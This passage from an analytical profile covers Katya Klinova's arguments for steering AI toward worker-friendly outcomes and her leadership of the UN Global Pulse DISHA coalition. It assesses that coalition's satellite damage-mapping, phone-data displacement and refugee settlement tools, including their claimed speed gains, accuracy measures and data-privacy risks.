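Seamans objected to taxing job-replacing technology because nobody can identify it in advance, and the same problem applies to the seven questions. At the GovAI seminar he added that governments should first deal with weak unions, inequality and concentrated industries. Klinova's alternative was to steer technology through public research funding.

Public funders have to guess too, because early research can lead to products of either kind, as Klinova acknowledges in her chapter. But the harm from a bad grant is limited to wasted money, whereas a bad tax can keep a useful product off the market. She suggested prize competitions for AI that makes workers more productive, modeled on the US military's 2004 contest for driverless vehicles. Private investors put tens of billions of dollars into that field over roughly the next decade, though the contest was not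 the only reason.

In her 2021 interview at Brookings, she also said that a government cannot stay neutral by doing nothing, because tax and immigration policies already direct innovation toward too much automation.

In August 2023, Klinova and Korinek returned to the subject in a Brookings article, *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks*. By then, ChatGPT had raised fears for white-collar jobs too, but they knew of no standard-setting or international body that had included labor demand in its framework for assessing AI's risks. They proposed PAI's Guidelines to fill this gap and argued that uncertainty about who would lose did not justify ignoring the question.

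The article also proposed a safeguard, a "seed" basic income that would start as a very small payment and rise automatically if workers' share of income fell. This answers Seamans's objection better than anything in the 2021 paper, because the payment depends on what has already happened rather than on a forecast. Klinova and Korinek did not specify a trigger or an amount, and workers' share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

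### If machines could do every job

The seed income also fits Klinova's answer to Korinek about a future without work. She wanted good jobs to last through the transition and technology to advance no faster than the institutions that would redistribute its gains.

Klinova had several reasons for not relying on redistribution alone. At Brookings in 2021, she doubted that a democracy would be stable if a small elite controlled much of the economy's productive capacity and everyone else lived on transfers. In her 2023 summary of the Oxford chapter, she wrote that the winners from new technology have rarely shared power or wealth voluntarily. Even a country that taxed its AI companies heavily could refuse to share the money with foreigners, and most people would find that normal.

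Bell took the same side at the seminar. She thought persuading some companies to accept slightly lower profits would be easier than setting up large-scale redistribution. The poor uptake of PAI's job impact assessment counts against her optimism about companies, though it does not make redistribution any easier.

Klinova and Korinek did not treat paid work as good in itself. In their 2021 paper, they allowed that people might flourish far more if machines did all the work. The developers of those machines would then have a duty to find ways to share the gains without relying on wages.

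### Pro-worker AI

Much of what Klinova argued for is now called "pro-worker AI". In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025), Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty urged AI safety researchers to treat damage to people's work as part of their field. Klinova made a similar complaint that companies' "responsible AI" programs left jobs out.

Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI*, a more detailed proposal, defines technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. It sorts technologies into five types. Those that create new tasks for people are always pro-worker, and those that automate existing tasks never are. The effect is uncertain for the other three, which make workers more productive, improve existing machines, or let people do work that used to need another field's expertise. Klinova and Korinek had also argued that the effect is uncertain for the first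 of these three, known as labor-augmenting technology.

This test is easier to apply than the seven questions, because a developer can ask whether a product creates new tasks without tracing its effects on suppliers and competitors. It is also narrower, since a product might create valuable new work for a few experts while total demand for labor fell.

The Brookings proposal's nine policies include some that Klinova had supported, such as taxing labor and software more evenly, running prize competitions and giving workers a say. But Klinova holds AI companies responsible for how their products affect jobs, while the proposal states that making AI work well for workers is not the responsibility of individual firms and calls for public policy to change their incentives.

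## Building shared AI tools for humanitarian work at the United Nations

At UN Global Pulse, Klinova works on AI that has few paying customers, unlike the commercial products she tried to change at PAI. She leads Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action (DISHA), a coalition that builds shared tools for crisis response. The tools find damaged buildings in satellite images, track population movements with phone data and map refugee settlements.

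### Her posts and her part in the work

Klinova has had several titles at the United Nations, probably for much the same job. UN Global Pulse listed her as DISHA Strategy Lead in an undated staff list. She was Head of Data and AI when she co-wrote an article about DISHA in September 2024, and Head of AI for Humanitarian and Development Use in a 2025 announcement. Aspen Digital listed her in 2026 as Head of AI for Humanitarian and Development Action. UN Global Pulse called her "the head of DISHA" in July 2026, and there is no sign of a later change.

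Klinova seems to have joined DISHA after others had started it. Its team has attended the AI for Good summit in Geneva every year since 2023, and she was still at PAI in June of that year. UN Global Pulse's *What is DISHA?* lists the founders as Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm), the consulting firm McKinsey, the Jain Family Institute and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, under UN Global Pulse's leadership. They first called the project the Global Data Access Initiative.

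The credits for the first version of the damage assessment tool list Klinova under "Strategy", and a 2026 update from UN Global Pulse credits her with "Strategy and program leadership". Andreas Kortis heads product and Radityo Eko Prasojo leads technology. Google's researchers made the main AI models, and McKinsey's AI arm, QuantumBlack, developed the phone-data tool. It is unclear which decisions were Klinova's, but she was still running DISHA in July 2026.

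### One negotiation for many organizations

After almost any disaster, aid organizations ask the same questions: how many people it affected, where they are sheltering and what it destroyed. Companies often hold data that the organizations could use to answer them. If ten aid organizations each made a deal with three companies, they would need 30 agreements, but they need only 13 if each organization and company signs one with DISHA instead.

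DISHA's method has five steps:

1. Find an analysis that many aid organizations need.
2. Pool their demand, so that the team can approach a data provider on behalf of all of them.
3. Negotiate access once, and choose and test an AI model.
4. Analyze the data inside the provider's own systems.
5. Give authorized users anonymized totals, never individual records.

The last two steps apply to phone data. Satellite images don't identify phone users, and the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) publishes most of what it finds in them.

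The founders contribute money, unpaid staff, technology and advice. Google Research supplies AI models, McKinsey lends engineers, and Globe Telecom, a Philippine mobile operator, provides phone data. UNOSAT contributes expert analysts. Aid organizations such as the World Food Programme and Catholic Relief Services help choose the problems and test the tools.

### Finding damaged buildings

UNOSAT's analysts used to find damage by comparing satellite images by eye, which could take 10 to 14 days after a large disaster. *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response* (Bromley, Jauer and Matias) describes how the new tool works.

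An analyst first obtains high-resolution images of the area from before and after the disaster. This can take several days, and thick cloud can make the images useless. Google's Open Buildings model then outlines the buildings. A second model, SKAI Zero-Shot, uses only the later image to produce a heatmap of probable damage, so analysts know where to look first.

For a fuller assessment, the analysts compare the two images themselves for a sample of buildings and label the damage. Another version of SKAI learns from those labels and classifies the remaining buildings, possibly thousands. An analyst reviews and corrects the results before UNOSAT releases them to aid organizations. For sensitive areas, only selected humanitarian staff receive them.

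SKAI needs at least 500 examples each of damaged and undamaged buildings to work well, and some disaster areas don't have that many damaged buildings. In tests, a large and balanced sample was key to reaching an accuracy of 0.75 or more, where 1 is perfect. A high score can still mislead if damage is rare. If 5 percent of buildings are damaged, a model that marks every building as intact scores 0.95.

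### What "six times faster" measures

The best-known claim about DISHA is that it locates damage six times faster than UNOSAT's manual work. UNOSAT's team compared manual and AI-assisted assessments of nine past disasters, including a volcanic eruption in Tonga and floods in Rwanda. On average, AI assistance cut the time needed for "directional findings" by a factor of six, to under a day, and increased the area covered by a factor of seven.

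Directional findings show only roughly where the damage is, so the figure does not describe a finished assessment. Bromley and colleagues gave no times for individual disasters and did not specify the point from which they measured. In *Scaling What Matters*, its annual report for 2025, UN Global Pulse says initial results take one to two days once suitable images are available, compared with up to two weeks by hand. The one-to-two-day estimate excludes time spent waiting for clear skies.

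Later accounts also overstate the claim. The Paris Peace Forum's *Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Act* (2025) repeats it without the baseline. UN Global Pulse's 2024 annual report, *Innovating for a Future-Ready United Nations*, says organizations are identifying where to deliver food, shelter and medical care up to six times faster, but the nine-disaster test did not measure that.

UNOSAT applied the tool in six live disasters in 2025. In five, it helped mainly by outlining buildings, which saved analysts weeks of work. Poor images or the pattern of damage sometimes prevented a full classification. The sixth was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October. The tool gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings across 3,776 square kilometers, and UNOSAT published the results.

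The UN Development Programme used those maps to estimate how much debris there was and where it lay, in days instead of weeks. It put the total at more than 4.8 million tonnes, and Jamaica's prime minister cited the analysis in a briefing to Parliament. This is the clearest case of a DISHA product informing a government's decisions.

UNOSAT later compared the tool's Jamaican maps with manual ones and found similarity scores (r²) of 0.84 to 0.94. UN Global Pulse considers anything above 0.8 good enough for operational use. The scores mean the two sets of maps largely agreed on where damage was concentrated, but they are weaker evidence of how much damage there was. If r² is the usual squared correlation, it would equal 1 even if the tool had found exactly half as many damaged buildings in every area as the manual maps showed.

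By the 2026 update, the tool had served in 11 emergencies in nine countries.

### Following displaced people in the Philippines

DISHA's second tool, Socio-Economic Mapping, uses phone activity to estimate where people have gone. It compares the number of people in each municipality with the usual level and colors the map red for an abnormal inflow and blue for an outflow. A separate model, trained on census data and patterns of phone use, estimates poverty. UN Global Pulse's *Globe Telecom joins the DISHA partners' coalition* explains that the tool is meant to help aid reach people where they have fled, not only in the hardest-hit areas.

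Globe and UN Global Pulse signed a standing agreement in December 2024, which Globe (2025) announced the following April. The agreement provides daily anonymized data on more than 50 million subscribers, about half the country's mobile users. From June 2025 the tool ran during at least six disasters, including typhoons and earthquakes, that affected about 5.6 million people. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people got help sooner.

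Three UN bodies and Catholic Relief Services had officially signed up as users by the end of 2025. According to the same annual report, the tool supported more than 10 nongovernmental organizations, a higher number perhaps because many received its summaries without using the dashboard. The report gives no example of the tool changing where aid went.

Phone data have known gaps. *Mobile data for humanitarian action* (Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a study for the mobile industry's trade body, describes a project in Ghana that uses census and survey data to correct for who owns a phone. UN Global Pulse's descriptions of the Philippine tool mention no such correction for its population maps. A typhoon can also knock out phone masts, which could make a crowded town look empty. Users would need to check the map against reports from the ground, and DISHA trains them in the map's limitations.

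### Mapping refugee settlements

The third tool reuses the first step of the damage assessment. Open Buildings outlines the shelters in a satellite image, and people check the result. The last big manual effort to map shelters, about four years before the July 2026 summit, covered 40 major settlements and took four to six analysts 14 months, or 1.4 to 2.1 person-months per settlement.

The settlement-mapping tool is the least proven of the three. UN Global Pulse now describes mapping settlements in "minutes instead of months", which presumably excludes the time for human checks. It planned to map about 60 settlements by mid-2026, out of nearly 1,000 formal ones worldwide. In July 2026 it announced that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, was joining DISHA to validate the tool and deploy it widely, but it did not say how many settlements had been mapped.

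### The argument for coalitions and public money

Klinova and Yolanda Botti-Lodovico of the McGovern Foundation, one of DISHA's founders, explained the reasoning behind DISHA in *AI could transform disaster response*. Both had a professional interest in the article's conclusion. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page dates the article to 3 September 2024.

Klinova and Botti-Lodovico observe that markets have never spread the gains from technology widely by themselves. After the Industrial Revolution, it took regulators, unions and public spending to spread them. Most AI investment now serves richer countries. The technology for better disaster response already exists, but aid organizations have no reliable way to get it. Klinova and Botti-Lodovico therefore want coalitions to match AI to humanitarian needs, and governments to provide steady funding alongside companies and philanthropists.

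DISHA's history supports the point about access. *Machine Learning-based Damage Assessment for Disaster Relief* (Xu and Khaitan, 2020) presented Google's research four years before UNOSAT tested DISHA's tool. The World Food Programme had also helped to develop SKAI. But UNOSAT lacked a version that fitted its analysts' work, as well as the training and legal agreements to use it.

Their model is GAVI, the vaccine alliance, which brought governments, charities and companies together to vaccinate more than half of the world's children who would otherwise have gone without. The comparison works for pooling demand but less well for funding. GAVI buys vaccines in bulk, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep making them. DISHA gets its main models, engineers and phone data free, so its suppliers earn nothing from serving it. The public funding proposed in the article could change that, but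 only if some of it paid for data and software.

In a later essay for the Windfall Trust, a group she advises on sharing the gains from AI, Klinova extends the argument to what she calls "pro-development AI", meaning AI designed for the problems of lower-income countries and with the people who live there. She writes that even an AI that could discover any drug might never be used on diseases that mainly affect the poor, because those drugs would earn little. If AI remains better at some tasks than others, some useful abilities may never be developed. Her example is AI that raises productivity in informal services, where much of the workforce in poorer countries works and where she expects today's language models to do little. She calls DISHA a prototype of the larger platform she wants. DISHA's three tools all concern disasters and displacement, so it has not yet tested the idea on problems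 of work.

### Sensitive data, free help and stalled pilots

Information that helps an aid worker find displaced people can also help an armed group find them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned in an interview with GZERO Media that data collected to deliver food or medicine could be exploited in conflict zones. To reduce this risk, DISHA removes identifying details, shares only totals and vets every user. These measures protect individuals better than groups, since a map can reveal where a community has fled without naming anyone. The danger is smaller after a typhoon than in a war, and DISHA would need stricter limits on access before it offered the phone tool in a conflict.

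DISHA also relies heavily on a few companies, including Google and McKinsey, as Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) noted. Colquhoun and colleagues present the Philippine project as a success but warn that fully pro bono arrangements rarely scale, because operators keep paying for staff, equipment and legal compliance. DISHA's open-ended agreement with Globe and SKAI's open-source code give it some protection. But in 2026 DISHA built newer Google models, which Google provides free of charge, into the damage tool. This probably improved the maps but increased its dependence on Google. UN Global Pulse still lists no national government among DISHA's partners.

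Klinova and Botti-Lodovico acknowledge that too many projects of this kind stop at the pilot stage. DISHA tries to avoid this by keeping its tools running between disasters and using standard agreements, so new users don't need a special contract. The damage tool has moved past the pilot stage, and 71 percent of UNOSAT's analysts had trained on it by the end of 2025.

The phone tool is harder to spread because each new country needs a phone company willing to share its data and a legal basis for doing so, even if the software costs little to copy. DISHA's work with Globe began in 2023, and the first agreement had to go through a third party because of the UN's unusual legal status. Colquhoun and colleagues found that such partnerships can take 12 to 18 months to formalize. Three years after the work with Globe began, the tool still covers one country.
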